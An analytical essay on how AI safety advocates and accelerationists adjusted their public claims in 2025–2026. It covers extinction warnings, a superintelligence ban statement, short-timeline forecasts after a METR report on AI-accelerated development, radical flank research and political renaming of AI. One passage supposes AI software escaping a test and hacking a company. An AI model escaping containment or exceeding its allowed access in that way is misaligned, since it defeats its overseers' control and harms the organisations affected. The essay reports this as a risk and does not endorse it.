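Some safety advocates have not softened their claims in response to critics. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title nearly states their full thesis, that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, every human being will die. Yudkowsky had made the same prediction in TIME in March 2023, and the book's title shows no sign that he softened it after two and a half years of being called a doomer.

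The following month the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there was broad scientific agreement that developers could build it safely and strong public support for doing so. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported more than 50,000 signatories. The statement is the fairest comparison with the pause letter because the same organisation published both. The new demand was narrower, since it covered only superintelligence, but the six-month pause requested in 2023 had become a ban that might never end. The statement is therefore evidence against the claim, based on the words "pause" and "pace", that safety advocates backed down.

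Some warnings grew even sharper in November 2026, two months after the government's campaign against effective altruists. Mother Jones collected several of them. Kokotajlo wrote that the intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI builds better AI, seemed to be coming in 2027 "after all", and that he was "scared, sad, and angry". Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board speaking for himself, saw a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government.

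They were reacting to a report METR had published on 5 November. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI development there, measured by scores on well-specified tests, was going very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI.

New evidence caused the sharper tone, but it was weaker than the tone suggests. Anthropic removed the most important data from the public version, saying the data would help competitors. Soon afterwards, OpenAI published more detailed data and found only a small speed-up on a similar measure. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and was among the most alarmed, agreed that the debate needed far more concrete evidence. Mowshowitz took the danger in 2027 seriously but wrote in thezvi that there had been "too much updating". The magazine had picked the most frightening quotations it could find, and it said that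 most people in the field expected such extreme risks to be a few years away.

Even so, these forecasts suggest that ridicule did not make advocates cautious. Christiano and Kokotajlo named periods short enough for critics to check their forecasts soon, whereas someone who mainly wanted to avoid looking like a failed prophet would choose a distant date or none.

### Whether blunt and moderate advocates help each other

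Amodei thinks blunt advocates hurt moderate ones, because extreme language causes a backlash that also blocks modest rules. Mowshowitz made the opposite complaint in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, accusing Amodei of presenting himself as the sensible man between two extremes while "striking down anyone who speaks too plainly". If a well-known executive calls plain talk about extinction quasi-religious, legislators have a respectable excuse to ignore it.

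A movement's most radical members can help or hurt its moderates, which sociologists call a "radical flank effect". Herbert Haines found in 1984 that donations to moderate American civil rights organisations rose as more militant groups became prominent. In 2022 Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg ran two experiments, with 2,772 participants, on the animal rights and climate movements. People supported a moderate group more when they had also read about a radical one, because the moderates then looked less extreme. Radical tactics such as damaging property had this effect, but a radical agenda alone didn't.

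That result counts against the idea that Yudkowsky makes Amodei look reasonable, because Yudkowsky's demands are radical but his tactics are books, essays and interviews. The experiments give no reason to expect that his book alone helped the moderates. They also don't justify violence, which can discredit a movement in ways that a short experiment wouldn't detect.

The events of September 2026 suggest that a blunt warning can at least get a moderate proposal noticed. Within about two days of Coxon's thread, the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" and a former British Treasury minister asked for a treaty on superintelligence, Lichtenberg reported. Amodei's essay appeared on the fourth day. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto expected people to receive it well, partly because "others have paved the way". The essay's mild wording then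 made it easy for competitors to support it. Altman, whose company was Anthropic's main rival, could hardly have endorsed Coxon's claim that both companies were gambling with everyone's lives, but he wrote that he agreed with Amodei "that we need to pace the frontier", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

Amodei's moderation did little to protect him from his opponents. Trump refused the slowdown, and a Chinese state newspaper attacked the essay as an attempt to hold back China's AI. Eight months after Amodei had warned against doomerism, headlines grouped him with the doomers. Mowshowitz had noticed the same habit in July, when many opponents of the employees' letter ignored its distinction between preparing to slow down and slowing down. If critics will call people doomers whether they ask for a ban or for better tools, asking for less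 gains them nothing from those critics. The 1,224 signatures suggest that it may still gain them allies.

Moderate wording also has a drawback for those who want to state the danger bluntly. Readers of the employees' letter might understand "emerging risks" to mean software that escapes a test and hacks a company, while some signatories meant the end of humanity. A government could then solve the smaller problem and believe it had answered the letter. Soares called the wording "mealy-mouthed". Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was deliberately ambiguous but thought it was the right decision.

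### How accelerationists changed their own claims

Accelerationists have changed their language at least as much. In 2022 the founders of e/acc wrote about thermodynamics and the spread of intelligence through the universe, and expressed no special loyalty to biological life. By 2026 the best-known slogan for building AI quickly was the Defense Department's "AI DOMINANT", which was about the United States. Officials who want voters to support data centres can't easily tell them that it may not matter whether their descendants are human.

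Critics had made exactly that charge against e/acc, but, as with the safety advocates' changes, the evidence does not show that criticism caused the change. The people who talk about dominance are mostly officials and investors, not e/acc's pseudonymous founders, and none of them has said that criticism of e/acc led them to nationalism. A change of government is a better explanation, since people who favoured rapid development took office in January 2025 under a president who had campaigned on putting America first. Andreessen had also made the argument in June 2023, before the attacks grew loud, when he wrote that the greatest risk of AI was that China would win global dominance and the West would not.

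The retreat is therefore more a change in who gets heard. E/acc still exists alongside the tech right, and Verdon hasn't renounced his physics.

Trump's attempt to rename AI fits the timing better. He held his poll on X in the weeks after Coxon's thread, when public hostility to data centres was high and the word "AI" had become a liability. But he said "Superior Intelligence" would be "far more elegant and accurate", Mother Jones reported, and he didn't mention the warnings. He also likes renaming things, as he had shown with the Gulf of Mexico and the Defense Department. His critics may well have prompted the new name, but the evidence doesn't establish that they did.

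The name he finally adopted, "Super Intelligence", was an odd choice for someone who wanted to calm people down. Safety advocates had used "superintelligence" for years to mean a machine far more capable than any human, and it is what Sanders and the 50,000 signatories want to ban. The White House now uses almost the same word for all AI, including software that sorts email, so campaigners who ask Congress to prohibit superintelligence may first have to explain that they don't mean AI of every kind.
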